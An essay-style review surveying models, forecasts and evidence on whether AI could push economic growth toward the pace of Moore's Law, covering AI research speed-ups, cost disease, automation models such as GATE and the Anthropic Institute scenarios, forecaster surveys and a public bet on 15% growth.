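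If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come from better algorithms and more training computation, but growth in training computation hasn't accelerated. If each used to provide half of the progress, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computers for experiments, and if labour and computing matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up.

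If computing makes up two thirds of research effort instead of half, the same tripling takes 27 times the labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling AI progress would take about a fivefold labour speed-up. It disputes Anthropic's claim that doubling would take about a fortyfold speed-up, roughly ten times the gain the company had observed.

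Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to that tenfold estimate. But self-reports of this kind were wrong in METR's trial, and even a twelvefold speed-up would not clearly pass the test of Cunningham and colleagues. If the speed-up rose from fourfold in March 2026 to twelvefold in October, it tripled in seven months. At 14 index points a year, models gained about 8 points in that time, so the speed-up grew 13% per point. At 29 points a year, the recent pace on Anthropic's index according to dprkay, they gained 17 points, so it grew 6.5% per point. Both rates are below the test's 15% threshold, even if people's work counts as all research effort, though the two indexes may not use quite the same scale.

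So Anthropic's research could be twice as fast without sustaining its own acceleration. The test assumes that outside inputs stop growing, but they are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The test is also easier to pass if returns to research are higher. At Epoch AI's 10-fold estimate of algorithmic progress, the threshold is 7.3%, and 13% per point would be well above it.

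### Mathematics, where answers are easy to check

Mathematics shows what automated research can do when answers are easy to check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day.

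A month earlier, OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 math problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model produced 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, or about 9% of the total. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. That left roughly 400 for people to read.

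*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year, so the pace was 16 times the record. That is slightly more than the 14-fold speedup that technology in general would need for an economy like today's to grow as fast as Moore's Law.

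The count covers a fixed list of famous problems, though, and at this pace the other 68 would be solved in just over a year. It shows that AI can make research in a field many times more productive, but not how long the acceleration would last once AI ran out of problems it could solve.

Some AI research is like this, such as making programs run faster, where Claude's measured gains are largest. But testing whether a new model design works at full scale can take a training run of several months. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on nine problems out of ten, which hardly mattered when another attempt required only a prompt. A laboratory that had to test each idea with a large training run could tolerate very few such failures.

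## Why did Moore's Law not make the whole economy grow that fast, and would AI differ?

Computing is the best-documented example of a field advancing very quickly without much effect on the economy. The economist Charles Jones notes in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that an ordinary desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Over the same half-century, American output per person grew by about 2% a year and almost tripled.

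American productivity growth even slowed. Output per hour of work rose by 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007 but has risen by only 1.6% a year since, according to ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine?* (2025).

### Two percent of spending

An improvement in one sector raises total output in proportion to how much people spend on that sector:

contribution to growth = share of spending × rate of improvement

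Suppose computing accounts for 2% of all spending and improves at the pace of Moore's Law, 34.7% a year. It would then add 0.02 × 34.7 = 0.7 percentage points to annual economic growth. That is more than a quarter of a rich economy's growth, but only a fiftieth of the Moore's Law rate.

The share also changes as computing gets cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, people buy more computing when its price falls, but not enough to keep their spending on it constant. Spending on computing relative to everything else then falls by about 17% a year, half as fast as the price, and so halves every four years. If the elasticity is above one, spending on computing rises instead. The table shows how many percentage points computing would add to growth if nothing else improved:

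| Years elapsed | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 30 | 0.004 | 0.7 | 27 |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing and the rest of the economy were 0.5, computing would never raise output by more than about 4% in total, however long it kept improving. If the elasticity were 1.5, computing would take up 79% of spending after 30 years, and economic growth would be approaching the pace of Moore's Law.

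The share of American business income that goes to computers has stayed small. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that it rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that the elasticity is below one. But the share has fallen far more slowly than it would with an elasticity of 0.5 and prices falling as fast as Moore's Law. This is partly because much of information technology gets cheaper more slowly than chips do. People also kept finding new uses for computers, which nearly made up for the falling prices.

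### Cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the general pattern, now called *cost disease*, in 1967. Farms and factories became much more productive, so their products became cheap and their share of the economy shrank. Services that improved slowly took up a growing share of people's spending. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

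They apply this to automation in a model where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Machines' share of income rises as they take over more tasks but falls as their products get cheaper. These effects can balance if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. In one of their examples, machines end up doing nearly all tasks but account for only about a third of income, while the other two thirds goes to people for the few tasks they still do.

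If automation is the only source of progress, the long-run growth rate in this model is

growth = fraction of remaining human tasks automated per year ÷ (1 − elasticity)

At an elasticity of 0.5, 2% growth requires machines to take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth at the pace of Moore's Law requires them to take over 17% a year, so the human share of tasks would have to halve every four years.

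### What seventy years of automation did

Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly machines have taken over tasks by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several American industries and rate how automated each was in different decades. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

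With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.4% a year. For the economy to grow as fast as Moore's Law, tasks would have to be automated at a rate of 24% a year, fourteen times the historical rate. The human share of tasks would then halve in about three years instead of 41.

They also calculated that if machines had improved just as quickly but taken over no new tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their TFP growth. For AI, this suggests that spreading to more tasks matters much more than getting better at the tasks it already does.

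The numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation happened. In the main calculation, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that is infinitely productive at some tasks. If it did everything software does now, which is about 2% of the economy, output would rise by only 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. If it did all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, output would rise by about 18% at an elasticity of 0.3. This calculation assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs and were equally good at them, the same formula would give a gain of 48%. Spread over 15 years, that gain would add about 2.6 percentage points a year to growth.

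In their simulations, automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. For the first 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do everything or leave 3% of tasks to people for good. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Extrapolating these growth rates suggests that the economy would match the pace of Moore's Law in the early 2050s. That date may be too early, because the simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

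But AI could spread faster than computers did. In a scenario called "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that this scenario assumes automation comes too late, and expects growth of at least 30% by then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

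### The same formula, ten times the growth

Near-term estimates can differ just as widely without any disagreement about the model. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on TFP over ten years by multiplying four numbers. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs:

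| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The estimates differ because Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for each input, and the differences multiply. Both estimates predate AI agents that can do a day's work on their own, so the lower values for what AI can profitably do seem out of date.

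Even with much higher inputs, the formula couldn't produce growth at Moore's Law pace. If AI could do every task for free, the formula would give a TFP gain of 57%, labour's whole share. TFP would have to rise tenfold for an economy like today's to grow as fast as Moore's Law for ten years. However, the formula only counts savings on existing work, so it leaves out any effect of AI on research.

That omission could matter a great deal. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, and with the microscope, which helped people make further discoveries. The formula treats AI like the light bulb. Aghion and Bunel also used past technological revolutions to estimate that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. But past revolutions can't show whether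 AI will be faster than all of them.

### Moll and Imas's case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that growth could in theory explode, but they doubt it will happen in the next 10 to 15 years and consider growth of 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline.

They suggest thinking about how much richer people would become, because growth rates can make large changes sound small. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. At Moore's Law pace, it would be about 180 times as rich after 15 years. This exercise is a good check on careless forecasts, but it isn't evidence about AI, because anyone who had applied it to computers in 1970 would probably have rejected the 100-million-fold improvement that followed.

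Moll and Imas's stronger argument is that double-digit growth requires several things to happen together, including AI automating work quickly across the whole economy. Their doubts seem justified for physical work. Even at the more optimistic estimate of robot production for 2030, new robots would replace only about 1% of the world's workforce each year. Office work could change much faster, because software doesn't have to be built in factories.

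For the economy to grow as fast as Moore's Law, people would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI produces. New uses kept computers' share of income from collapsing, but it never grew large. People may prefer to get some services from other people. In Hanson's model, growth falls short of Moore's Law if such work still makes up more than 3.5% of output.

Someone also has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. A lack of buyers seems unlikely to limit growth permanently. If workers lose income, the owners of the machines gain it and can spend it or build more machines, though the transition could still cause a recession. Investment is the more serious problem, because an economy growing as fast as Moore's Law would have to invest far more of its output than the fifth that rich countries invest today.

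Moll and Imas also assume that AI-driven cyberattacks could destroy enough value to hold growth back. If a single attack destroyed 5% of output, an economy growing at the pace of Moore's Law would regain it in less than two months. Attacks on essential services could do much more damage, as Charles Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Suppose a service such as electronic payments makes up 2% of the economy and the elasticity is 0.3. An unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than 1%, but losing 90% of it would cut output in half.

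Finally, technology would have to improve explosively because AI automates research. AI research doesn't yet seem to sustain its own acceleration, but double-digit growth may not require explosive improvement. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could grow by more than 20% a year with 2017 production methods. Fast automation and heavy investment are therefore more necessary than explosive improvement in technology.

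Moll has bet $40,000 on this view. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll's side loses if American output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Moll's side staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the other side, which includes William MacAskill. At those odds, betting on fast growth makes money on average if the probability of such growth is above 20%.

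### Why AI might spread further than chips

Moore's Law made chips cheap, but people still did the work that used them. AI could take over the work people do, which earns them about 60% of all income. If AI did all of that work and the cost of that work fell at the pace of Moore's Law, annual growth would be about 21 percentage points higher, before counting any extra investment.

The cost of AI labour could also fall faster than that. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, better software and chips together reduce it at a continuous rate of about 147% a year. At that rate, AI would need to make up only about 24% of spending to add 34.7 percentage points to growth. But a faster fall in price also makes AI's share of spending shrink faster. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending on AI relative to everything else would halve every 11 months unless AI kept taking over new tasks.

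*The Great Inflection?* is a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu about whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth. Besiroglu argues that past machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes to everything around them, whereas AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once. Developers could also improve it by adding computing power, which they can buy much faster than they can train engineers.

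Besiroglu thinks output could rise by a factor of ten to a hundred even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. The bottleneck formula gives a lower range of at most 16-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 7-fold at 0.3, assuming unlimited AI labour and everyone working on the remaining quarter. An economy growing at Moore's Law pace would reach the first limit in eight years and the second in less than six.

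Clancy replies that machines have already replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators without speeding up growth. Rising wages have always encouraged firms to automate whatever people still do. Jones and Tonetti's data support Clancy's account of the past, because the automation rate has been fairly stable since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000. That rate would have to rise sharply for Besiroglu to be right about the future.

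If AI did differ, growth could accelerate long before AI could do every task. Potlogea and Ho report that in Epoch AI's GATE model, growth can exceed 20% once AI does 30% of economically useful tasks, but growth above 30% requires AI to do 50 to 70% of them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out.

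### Better at AI research, but not at everything

The gains from AI improving itself won't necessarily spread to the rest of the economy, because self-improvement requires only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability. Broad capability is the kind that raises economic output. If better algorithms improve it less and less, AI research could accelerate while output growth slows.

With the values that Chan and colleagues use for AI research, software progresses about 15 times as fast after a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency as it did at the start. Suppose the response of broad capability to a given percentage gain in efficiency shrinks in proportion to S^(−0.3), where S is software efficiency. Broad capability would then be improving only about twice as fast as at the start. If the exponent were −0.5, it would be improving at about half its original speed, despite the much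 faster progress in software.

The data shortage that could cause such a gap affects some skills much more than others. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise optimising code almost without limit. It is harder to check whether AI has calmed a frightened patient or negotiated a good contract. Skills that AI learns from mathematics and code may still carry over to other work, but it is unclear how far. Solving famous mathematical problems has little direct effect on economic output because little spending goes to mathematical research.

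### What GDP leaves out

People could also benefit from AI in ways that don't appear in economic statistics. GDP, the standard measure of economic output, counts goods and services at their market value. Suppose a family replaces a tutor who charges $2,000 a year with a free AI tutor. GDP falls by $2,000 a year until the family spends the money on something else, even though the child learns as much as before.

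Statisticians also largely miss the benefit of a new product becoming available, because they can track its price only once it is on sale. A cure for a disease might enter the statistics as a few hundred dollars of medicine, though patients would have paid far more for it.

GDP statistics can also overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider effects. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that they count large purchases of equipment straight away but miss many of the later productivity gains. Companies also often record the cost of training a model as a running expense, though it would add to GDP if they recorded it as an investment, like a new factory.

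These gaps are too small to explain why the economy never kept up with Moore's Law. If true growth had been 34.7% a year and statisticians had measured 2.5%, the figures would have missed about a 25-fold improvement in living standards every decade. Free services could plausibly explain part of the productivity slowdown since 2007, which adds up to about 13% of output by 2025. But GDP would capture AI-driven growth at Moore's Law pace only if people kept spending much of their income on the things that improved fastest. If those things became nearly free, GDP growth could stay modest while people's lives improved much faster.

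## What growth rates do economists, forecasters and AI companies expect?

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that economists and AI researchers have predicted AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual GDP growth over the next decade. Added to ordinary growth of 2%, even the highest forecast gives 32% a year, below the Moore's Law rate of 41% a year.

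Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes several early estimates near the bottom of that range. In 2023, McKinsey expected AI to add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, Goldman Sachs 1.5 points, and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2.8 points. With the largest of these increases, the economy would double about every 15 years. All three predate AI agents that can work on their own for hours, so later forecasts that state what AI will be able to do are more informative.

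### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. In the model, AI can affect the cognitive work in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which 62% of workers hold. AI doesn't directly affect other jobs, such as building and driving.

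The result depends mostly on three assumptions: the share of tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it raises productivity when they do. Multiplying the first two gives the share of all tasks done with AI.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
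| Share of all tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Its share of all tasks would have to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years, doubling every nine or ten months. The resulting growth rate is 15.4% a year compounded continuously, or 16.6% compounded annually. At that rate the economy doubles every four and a half years, less than half as fast as Moore's Law. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and don't present them as predictions.

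The extreme scenario also requires huge investment. In it, American GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026), compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. TFP is 13% higher than it would be without AI, but the capital stock is 56% larger, and the extra capital adds more to output than the better technology does. Since the capital stock in this model starts at 3.5 times annual output, 56% more capital would cost about $66 trillion. That is roughly $19 trillion a year until 2030 on top of ordinary investment, or about half of GDP.

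Korinek and colleagues allow for some of this money to come from abroad, and they acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than past saving rates suggest. If capital grew much less readily, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32%.

Research plays a surprisingly small part in the model. Its share of GDP doesn't depend on AI, so when GDP is 32% higher, research effort is also 32% higher. With returns to research of 0.35, this would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%. But most of that gain takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6% higher.

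Korinek and colleagues treat recursive self-improvement as "hard-coded" into the productivity gains they assume, rather than calculating how AI improves AI. They say that the effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. The extreme scenario assumes fast progress in AI and works out the effect on the economy, so it can't show whether automated AI research would lead to fast growth.

The model also can't produce sustained growth at the pace of Moore's Law, because AI never does physical work in it. Even if AI did all cognitive work at no cost, output would rise only about sixfold. An economy growing as fast as Moore's Law would reach that limit in about five years.

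### Jack Clark's $44 trillion

In a speech in Bangkok in October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted far faster change in all fields, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026). He also said that in the extreme scenario, under "singularity-like conditions", American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, a prospect he called outlandish, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

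The Chinese news agency 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) puts the gain at nearly 50%, but that compares 2030 with today, so it includes ordinary growth. It also reports Clark's argument that such a large expansion would require new industries and inventions. The model produces the same number without either. In its extreme scenario, AI does existing tasks more cheaply and creates no new ones for people, and Korinek and colleagues say the model can't produce a singularity.

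Clark gave a much lower forecast in a 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*. Clark predicted growth of 3 to 5%, rather than the 20 to 30% that some enthusiasts expected, partly because the physical world is slow to change. Clark may still expect this, since the $44 trillion in the speech depends on conditions that may not be met.

### Why GATE grows so much faster

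*GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, describes a model in which AI progress depends on investment instead of being assumed. Investors pay for chips and data centres, and the added computing power makes AI more capable, which lets it take over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more computing power.

Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that growth during the period of automation is 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3%, or 6 to 60% a year. The upper part of this range is faster than Moore's Law. In the model's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, a result that Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* notes with some disbelief. Growth would have to jump to almost eight times its usual rate within months, so the default timing looks wrong even if the mechanism is right.

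Two features explain most of the difference from the Anthropic Institute's model. In GATE, enough computing power and innovation can eventually automate every task, including physical work. Investors in the model also expect automation to be so profitable that they move money from ordinary equipment into chips long before AI produces much. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, credits it with combining AI development, automation and investment in one framework, including the costs of adjusting investment quickly.

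In a simpler calculation, cheap AI workers could produce such rates even without better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If software used that hardware as efficiently as the brain does, and each AI worker produced as much as an average American worker, the economy would grow by 30% a year while saving only 20% of its output. By the same equation, saving 23% would be enough for growth at the pace of Moore's Law.

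The weak point is that the AI workers, which cost $15,000 each, would have to produce a great deal with very few buildings and machines. At that growth rate, all capital, including the AI workers, would be worth only about two thirds of a year's output, compared with three years' output or more today.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI only helps people. In Agent World, it can replace workers and researchers completely, and firms can create more AI workers by buying more computers. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with different inputs. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, where the median was 4.6%.

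AI able to do all work adds less than four percentage points to growth partly because Sytsma assumes the price of computing falls by 15% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 26 times as much computing after 20 years. If AI chip performance per dollar kept growing at its recent 49% a year, a dollar would buy about 2,900 times as much. The result depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing can support. The highest value Sytsma uses for this is 1,000 times the lowest, and many simulations have too few AI workers to transform the economy within 20 years.

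The highest simulations are far above the average, with Agent World's GDP in 2045 several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. For a thousandfold gap, Agent World would have to grow by an average of about 44% a year for two decades, slightly faster than Moore's Law. Sytsma warns that such results may be implausible and that this growth would probably cause changes the model leaves out.

Growth accelerates most when AI makes up over 90% of the research workforce. Sytsma puts the advantage over Tool World in 2045 at more than 15 percentage points in one passage and at 25 or more in another, so the exact size is unclear. Economies that automate only 10 to 50% of their researchers gain little. This fits the feedback models, in which partial automation has a small effect until it nears a threshold.

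### What forecasters say when asked

The most detailed survey so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered economists, AI experts (about half company staff and half policy researchers), members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Respondents forecast the average annual growth of American GDP over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, first overall and then for three paths of AI progress.

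On the rapid path, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost and just as reliably. It can finish research in months or days that used to take years, and robots can help in any home or factory. These are the median forecasts:

| Group (number who forecast GDP) | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
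| Economists (64) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (47) | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters (35) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public (261) | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even if AI surpassed people at most work by 2030, the median economist would expect growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. Economists gave this scenario a 14% probability on average. AI experts are more optimistic, but their median upper estimate for the same scenario and period is 9.3% a year.

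The survey doesn't show how many people expect growth close to Moore's Law, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they combined the individual forecasts into distributions, and some experts had forecast much more. The sample may also be unusual, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Reweighting the economists for experience and location made little difference, but it can't correct for differences in opinion between those who took part and those who didn't.

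The Forecasting Research Institute ran another survey on how different the world would look, rather than on economic growth. About 80% of each group surveyed expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026, according to EconoTimes.

The public's expectations about AI seem to imply faster growth than the public forecasts. For the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then. When Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into their model, the median result was 5.3% annual growth, more than twice the 2.4% that the public forecast in the other survey. The two surveys used different samples at different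 times, however. Either people underestimate what such AI would do for the economy, or the model overestimates it.

### Money on the table

EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that in the public bet on 15% growth that Moll joined, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is betting alongside MacAskill on fast growth, while Robin Hanson is on Moll's side. Hanson's own model gives growth of 45% a year once machines can do every job, but it doesn't predict when that will happen, so siding with Moll doesn't contradict it.

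In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the optimists would win the bet nearly four years before its deadline at the end of 2033. But they could win with growth of 15%, which is far below the pace of Moore's Law.

### The forecasts on one scale

All growth rates in this table are compounded annual rates, so the threshold for Moore's Law is 41%. The figures are not equally likely, because some are expectations and others only show what would follow from particular assumptions.

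| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Date | Moore's Law pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, all groups | 2.4–2.5% | 28–29 | 2025–29 | No |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 20 | 2045–49 | No |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 5.3% | 13 | 2045–49 | No |
| Clark's 2025 forecast | 3–5% | 14–23 | Not given | No |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 | Next 10–15 years | No |
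| Sytsma, Agent World average | 5.8% | 12 | 2025–45 | Only in the highest runs |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 5.5% | 13 | Year to January 2030 | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 16.6% | 4.5 | Year to January 2030 | No |
| Threshold for the bet | 15% per person | 5 | By the end of 2033 | No |
| *GATE*, default run | 23% | 3.3 | 2027 | No |
| *GATE*, while AI automates work | 6–60% | 1.5–12 | Varies | At the upper end |
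| Erdil and Besiroglu, even odds | 30% or more | 2.6 or less | By 2100 | Possibly |

No surveyed group's median forecast comes close to the pace of Moore's Law. In the models that do reach that pace, AI can eventually do all work or speeds up its own research, as in the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues.

### Can economic history predict the next acceleration?

Some forecasts extend past trends and ignore the details of AI. Hanson describes history as a series of jumps, from foraging to farming to industry, each bringing much faster growth than the last. His median estimate was that the economy would be doubling every one to two years by about 2025, but doubling still takes about 23 years. Two jumps are also far too few to estimate the date of a third.

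David Roodman's 2020 analysis instead fits a single accelerating curve to the historical record. Erdil and Besiroglu note that people reasonably disagree about how well such curves fit the distant past and how reliable the data are. A similar curve produced the failed prediction that population would become infinite in 2026. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated accelerating technology, but was reluctant to forecast GDP growth from it in *The Singularity Is Near*, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*.

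History is more useful as evidence of how growth can accelerate. When the food supply limited population, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop made growth accelerate. It broke down when people in richer countries began having fewer children, and world growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. AI workers could restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more of them.

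The historical record supports the idea that growth could accelerate again if AI can replace researchers, but it can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do that. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by growth of at least 30% a year by 2100. They cite Tom Davidson's 2021 estimate of a 30% chance this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. Both estimates are judgements informed by models, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against placing much confidence in theirs.

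### Why do informed people still disagree?

Karger and colleagues found in a survey that most of the disagreement about long-run growth was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. In 2025, Cunningham instead attributed the disagreement to different expectations of how capable AI will become.

Economists point out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise measured productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute, in an analysis described by EconoTimes, also lists shortages of energy and chips, slow construction of data centres, trade conflict and an ageing population. These are good reasons to expect little acceleration by 2030, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s, when AI on the rapid path would have surpassed people at most work at least 15 years earlier. Expecting growth of only 3.5% then means believing that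 adoption would be as slow as it was for electricity, that governments would hold AI back, or that the tasks left to people would limit everything else. Some respondents may also have found the rapid path too implausible to answer as if it were true.

Forecasts can depend more on what a model includes than on who builds it. Anton Korinek co-wrote both the Anthropic Institute's scenarios and the six-year simulation. In the scenarios, AI adds 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, while in the simulation automated research makes output infinite. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that most economists who study AI leave out recursive self-improvement, and that most work on explosive growth leaves out the practical constraints on running an AI laboratory. Each omission moves that group's forecasts in the direction it already favours, down for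 the economists and up for those who study explosive growth.

GDP barely differs between the three Anthropic Institute scenarios before 2028, so data on how people use AI could distinguish them sooner. Korinek and colleagues assume that the share of all tasks done with AI rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 2% by the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one.
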